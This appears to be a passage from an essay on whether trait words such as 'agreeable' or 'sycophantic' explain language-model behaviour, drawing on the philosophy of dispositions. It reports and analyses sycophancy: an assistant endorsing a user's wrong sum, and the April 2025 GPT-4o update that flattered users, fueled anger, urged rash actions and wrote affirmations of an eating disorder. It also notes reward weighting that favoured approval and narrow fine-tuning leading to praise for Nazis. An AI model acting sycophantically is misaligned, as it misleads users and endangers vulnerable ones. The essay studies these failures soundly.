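Wine glasses and eggshells are both fragile but have different structures, which is the reason for distinguishing fragility from bonding. Similarly, two assistants from different developers could be equally agreeable and have entirely different weights.

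The argument looks even stronger for language models than for glass. The weights and the conversation about the accounts were enough to make "correct" a probable reply, and no step of the calculation uses a quantity called agreeableness, so the trait seems to add nothing to the explanation.

The weak point is the claim that if one set of properties is sufficient for an effect, no other properties helped cause it. McKitrick calls this the exclusion principle. Suppose a crimson cape provokes a bull. If being crimson was enough, the principle implies that being red had nothing to do with it, and it is hard to see how to decide which of the two properties was the cause. In a reply described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Schaffer points out that when a large round rock breaks a window, each half of the rock would have been enough to break it. We would not conclude from this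 that one half played no part in breaking the window.

The exclusion principle also rules out explanations that critics of traits want to keep. The electrical states of the computer chips are enough to produce a model's output, so under this principle the model's weights and activations would cause the output no more than its agreeableness does. A critic who prefers to explain the wrong sum by activations therefore can't apply the principle only to traits.

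### Program explanations

Frank Jackson helped to devise the redundancy argument, but he still saw a point in citing fragility. In a passage that McKitrick quotes, he says we learn from it that the glass broke because of its nature and not because of something peculiar about the blow. He and Philip Pettit later developed an account of how a property can explain an event without causing it.

In one of Jackson and Pettit's examples, a sealed flask cracks because the water inside is boiling. Particular molecules break the first bonds in the glass, but if those had missed, others would have broken them, because the water's temperature ensures that some molecules will crack the flask. Jackson and Pettit call explaining the crack by the temperature a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that a machine will produce a certain result without being one of the electrical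 events that produce it.

Agreeableness might explain the wrong answer in this way. If the user had written "Is 75 right?" instead of "I make that 75", the activations would have been different, but an agreeable assistant would probably still have endorsed the total. A complete record of the activations in one conversation shows how the assistant came to agree that time, but not that many other patterns of activations would have led to the same reply.

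This defense gives up the claim that the trait is a cause, and it may not apply to traits. Bliss and Fernandez (2010) argue in *Program explanation and higher-order properties* that the account works for higher-level properties but not for higher-order ones. In the usual sense of these terms, a higher-level property belongs to a whole because of its parts, as temperature belongs to a body of water. A higher-order property is the property of having some other property that plays a certain role. Prior and Jackson consider fragility a higher-order property, because on their view a fragile glass is one with some property that would make it break.

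If Bliss and Fernandez are right, the program explanation defense depends largely on what "agreeable" means. It fails if the word means "having something inside that produces agreement", which is a higher-order property. If the word instead refers to a measurable pattern across many activations, the trait is more like temperature. The defense therefore works best for traits that researchers have already identified independently.

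### Causes at the right level of generality

Traits could also be causes in the full sense. McKitrick adapts an example from Stephen Yablo in which a 21-pound package tips a crude scale that shows only whether something weighs more than 20 pounds. McKitrick thinks that weighing 21 pounds and weighing over 20 pounds can both cause the scale to tip, since anything that weighs 21 pounds also weighs over 20.

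Yablo further holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include whatever made the difference and leave out the rest. Weighing exactly 21 pounds is too specific, because a package of 22 pounds would also have tipped the scale. Weighing less than 30 pounds is too broad, because many packages under 30 pounds would not have tipped it. The proportional cause is weighing over 20 pounds.

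A developer could apply this standard to the household accounts by training several copies of the assistant the same way, changing only the random order of the examples. The copies would differ in billions of weights. If they all endorsed the wrong sum, the exact weights of any one copy would be more specific than the explanation needs, like the 21 pounds. If the developer then made some copies less agreeable, and those copies corrected the sum whatever their other differences, agreeableness above a certain level would be a better candidate for the cause than any particular set of weights.

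The same experiment could show that "agreeable" is too broad. Some copies might be warm, considerate and quick to apologize, yet correct every wrong total. In that case, the relevant trait would be deference to users about facts, not agreeableness as a whole.

A property can pass tests like these without being the cause if it always accompanies the cause. McKitrick discusses Ned Block's example of a metal rod that heats up and ignites a bomb. Because of the rod's composition, its electrical conductivity rises whenever its thermal conductivity does. The bomb would not have exploded without the rise in electrical conductivity, but only the rise in thermal conductivity caused the explosion. Similarly, if the developer's method of making copies less agreeable also made them check arithmetic more carefully, the more careful checking might be the sole cause of the result.

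Philosophers have not settled the matter, though several defend explanations that cite dispositions. McKitrick (2005), in *Are dispositions causally relevant?*, concludes that dispositions are causally relevant on the most plausible accounts of causal relevance. Vicente (2004), in *The role of dispositions in explanations*, argues that an explanation in terms of a disposition's basis is not always better, and that some explanations would be lost if people stopped citing dispositions.

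### Rozeboom and Nilsson

The psychologist William Rozeboom thought the debate had misunderstood what disposition words are for. In *Dispositions Revisited* (1973), he denies that if-then statements give these words their meaning, and treats the words as theoretical terms from an early stage of a science. He returned to the subject in a 1984 essay, "Dispositions Do Explain".

Solubility illustrates this view. People could say that sugar was soluble long before chemists could describe what makes it dissolve. That description explained what the term had referred to, and it would be odd to say that it showed solubility to be redundant. "Agreeable" might likewise refer to something in a model that researchers can't yet describe, and they would learn what it is by finding the mechanism.

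Boag would answer that naming an unknown cause does not explain the behavior. That is fair, but some names are more useful than others until an explanation is found. "Dormitive virtue" at least places the cause of sleep in the opium, where a chemist can look for it. A trait word is useful in the same way if it narrows the search for a cause, which it can do only if researchers are prepared to find no cause that fits the word.

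By contrast, Artur Nilsson's *Resurrecting the explanatory status of traits* doesn't treat trait explanations as placeholders for a material description. Nilsson accepts that material causes can explain how a personality forms. But he thinks that explaining behavior by personality means showing how the behavior fits into a coherent pattern, one that makes sense of why a rational being would act that way, given the abilities and reasons that usually go with the person's traits and worldview. He rejects the assumption, which personality psychologists have mostly made, that traits either reduce to material causes or explain nothing.

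On this view, a language model's training would explain how the assistant came to be agreeable, and its agreeableness would make sense of its reply about the accounts. Nilsson requires the pattern to be empirically adequate, so an appealing story about a character isn't enough. But his defense, like Fileva's account, applies to the assistant only if it acts for reasons.

Some psychologists would explain behavior directly by history, without the trait. In 2008 Field and Hineline argued against explaining behavior by dispositions, and proposed an account suited to causes that come long before their effects. *Why Dispositions Won't Go Away* (2009), a commentary on their article, calls their central arguments weak or implausible. For a language model, a purely historical explanation leaves out the weights, which are the only way training can affect later answers. Two models with the same weights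 will give the same probabilities to the same text, even if one went through months of training and the other is a copy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a developer explaining an unwelcome trait concerns GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to the model over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. It described what followed in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29, and more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2.

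The company wanted to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive. For an update of this kind, it first fine-tunes a model on examples of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

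According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward for a response is

*R* = (1 − *w*)*p* + *wu*

where *p* is the score from the main signal, *u* is the score from user feedback, and *w* is the weight on feedback. The numbers here are invented. Correcting a user's wrong sum gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, some of whom dislike being corrected. Endorsing the sum gets 0.6 and 0.9.

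| Weight on feedback (*w*) | Reward for correcting | Reward for endorsing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

A change that raises *w* by 0.2 leaves the correction ahead, so it looks harmless when engineers test it alone. Two such changes together put the endorsement ahead, and training then pushes the model toward agreeing.

The behavior went well beyond compliments and, according to OpenAI, included validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes users finding that the model agreed with them even when it should have objected. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

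Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch. By Sunday the company had decided the behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI says its concerns included risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior.

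### Three explanations of the same episode

People could explain a typical bad answer from the updated model in three ways, each of which suits a different question.

| Explanation | Question it answers | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The model was sycophantic | What do the flattery, the fueled anger and the support for rash decisions have in common, and what should users expect next? | Withdraw the model, and test later ones for sycophancy before release |
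| Training rewarded user feedback | Why was this version more sycophantic than the one before? | Change how much the feedback counts or how the company collects it, then retrain |
| The prompt invited agreement | Why did the model agree in this conversation, when it might have objected? | Change the standing instructions, or put the question more neutrally |

All three explanations could be true at once. The new rewards could have made the model sycophantic, and a sycophantic model might agree most readily when a message invites it to. OpenAI's response included remedies of each kind. It changed the instructions and restored the old version, and it said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

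The evidence for the three explanations is uneven. Restoring the old version undid every part of the update, so its success suggests that something in the update caused the sycophancy but doesn't show that the thumbs-up signal did. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. To isolate the signal's effect, engineers would have to repeat the training with every change except that one.

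A change in instructions could also explain the behavior. MacStories mentions contemporary reports that a change to the system prompt might have caused the problem, whereas OpenAI's fuller account attributes it to training. OpenAI says that Sunday's new instructions reduced much of the harm, but this doesn't show that the old instructions were to blame, because a fix can work without reversing the cause. A better test would run the old and new weights under both the old and new instructions. If the new weights were more sycophantic under either set, the instructions alone could not account for the change.

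The user's message can also explain a model's agreement. A model that merely follows requests might supply affirmations when a user asks for them, so unrequested praise for a bad plan is stronger evidence of sycophancy. To assess requested affirmations, it helps to compare them with the previous version's reply to the same message.

The trait adds something here to what is known about the training. OpenAI's engineers knew about the thumbs-up signal before the release, and the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but they had no test for it. The word "sycophantic" specifies what such a test should measure. The test would also catch a model that became sycophantic through memory or some change nobody has thought of yet, because the trait, like the temperature of the water in the flask, covers many routes to the same result.

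There is much less evidence that a single tendency inside GPT-4o produced all the reported behaviors. Fine-tuning on insecure code led to praise for Nazis, which was striking because the training was so narrow. ChatGPT users, by contrast, press the thumbs-up button in conversations on all kinds of topics, so rewarding their feedback could have strengthened flattery, encouragement of anger and support for rash decisions separately, with no common source in the model. OpenAI's two accounts don't include measurements of whether these behaviors rose and fell together.

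"Sycophantic" can also suggest a motive that nobody has established. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. Training that rewards answers people approve of will make such answers more frequent whether or not the model pursues approval. Ward and colleagues' proposed test for intention could help show whether GPT-4o pursued it.

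### When to keep, hold or drop a trait explanation

A trait can still be worth citing after we learn the mechanism behind it. Doctors understand a great deal about immune reactions, but they still say that a patient is allergic to penicillin so that nurses know what to avoid. A trait explanation is worth keeping if the behaviors it covers occur together in new conversations, if it improves predictions, and if it still holds when testers change details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a message or the random order of the training examples. It also has to suit the question. Someone choosing an assistant to check household accounts needs to know which ones defer to users, and a list of reward signals would be less useful for that.

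Often the pattern is clear and the predictions succeed, but nobody knows what causes the pattern. "Agreeable" can then serve as a placeholder, as in Rozeboom's account of early science. Whoever uses it this way should say where they expect to find the cause and what would persuade them that it isn't there. For the household accounts, the obvious next step is to vary the weights, the standing instructions and the user's message one at a time. If the endorsement of 75 appears with some weights and not others, whatever the instructions and message, researchers should look for its source inside the model and in the training that shaped it. Until they find it, the placeholder can justify not relying on the assistant's totals, but it gives an engineer very little idea of what to repair.

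Researchers should drop a trait explanation if the behaviors it is meant to explain have separate sources. Suppose they train an assistant to stop flattering users, and it still endorses as many wrong sums as before. One such result could mean that the training suppressed only the flattery and left a shared trait intact. But if other ways of reducing flattery, including changes to the model's activations, also fail to change how often it endorses wrong sums, the two habits have separate sources, and "defers to users about arithmetic" would be a better description than "agreeable".

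The trait is also the wrong explanation if the circumstances account for the behavior without it. For example, the prompt might tell the assistant never to contradict a customer. If even the least agreeable assistants endorse 75 under that instruction, and all of them answer 85 without it, the developer can fix the error by deleting the instruction.
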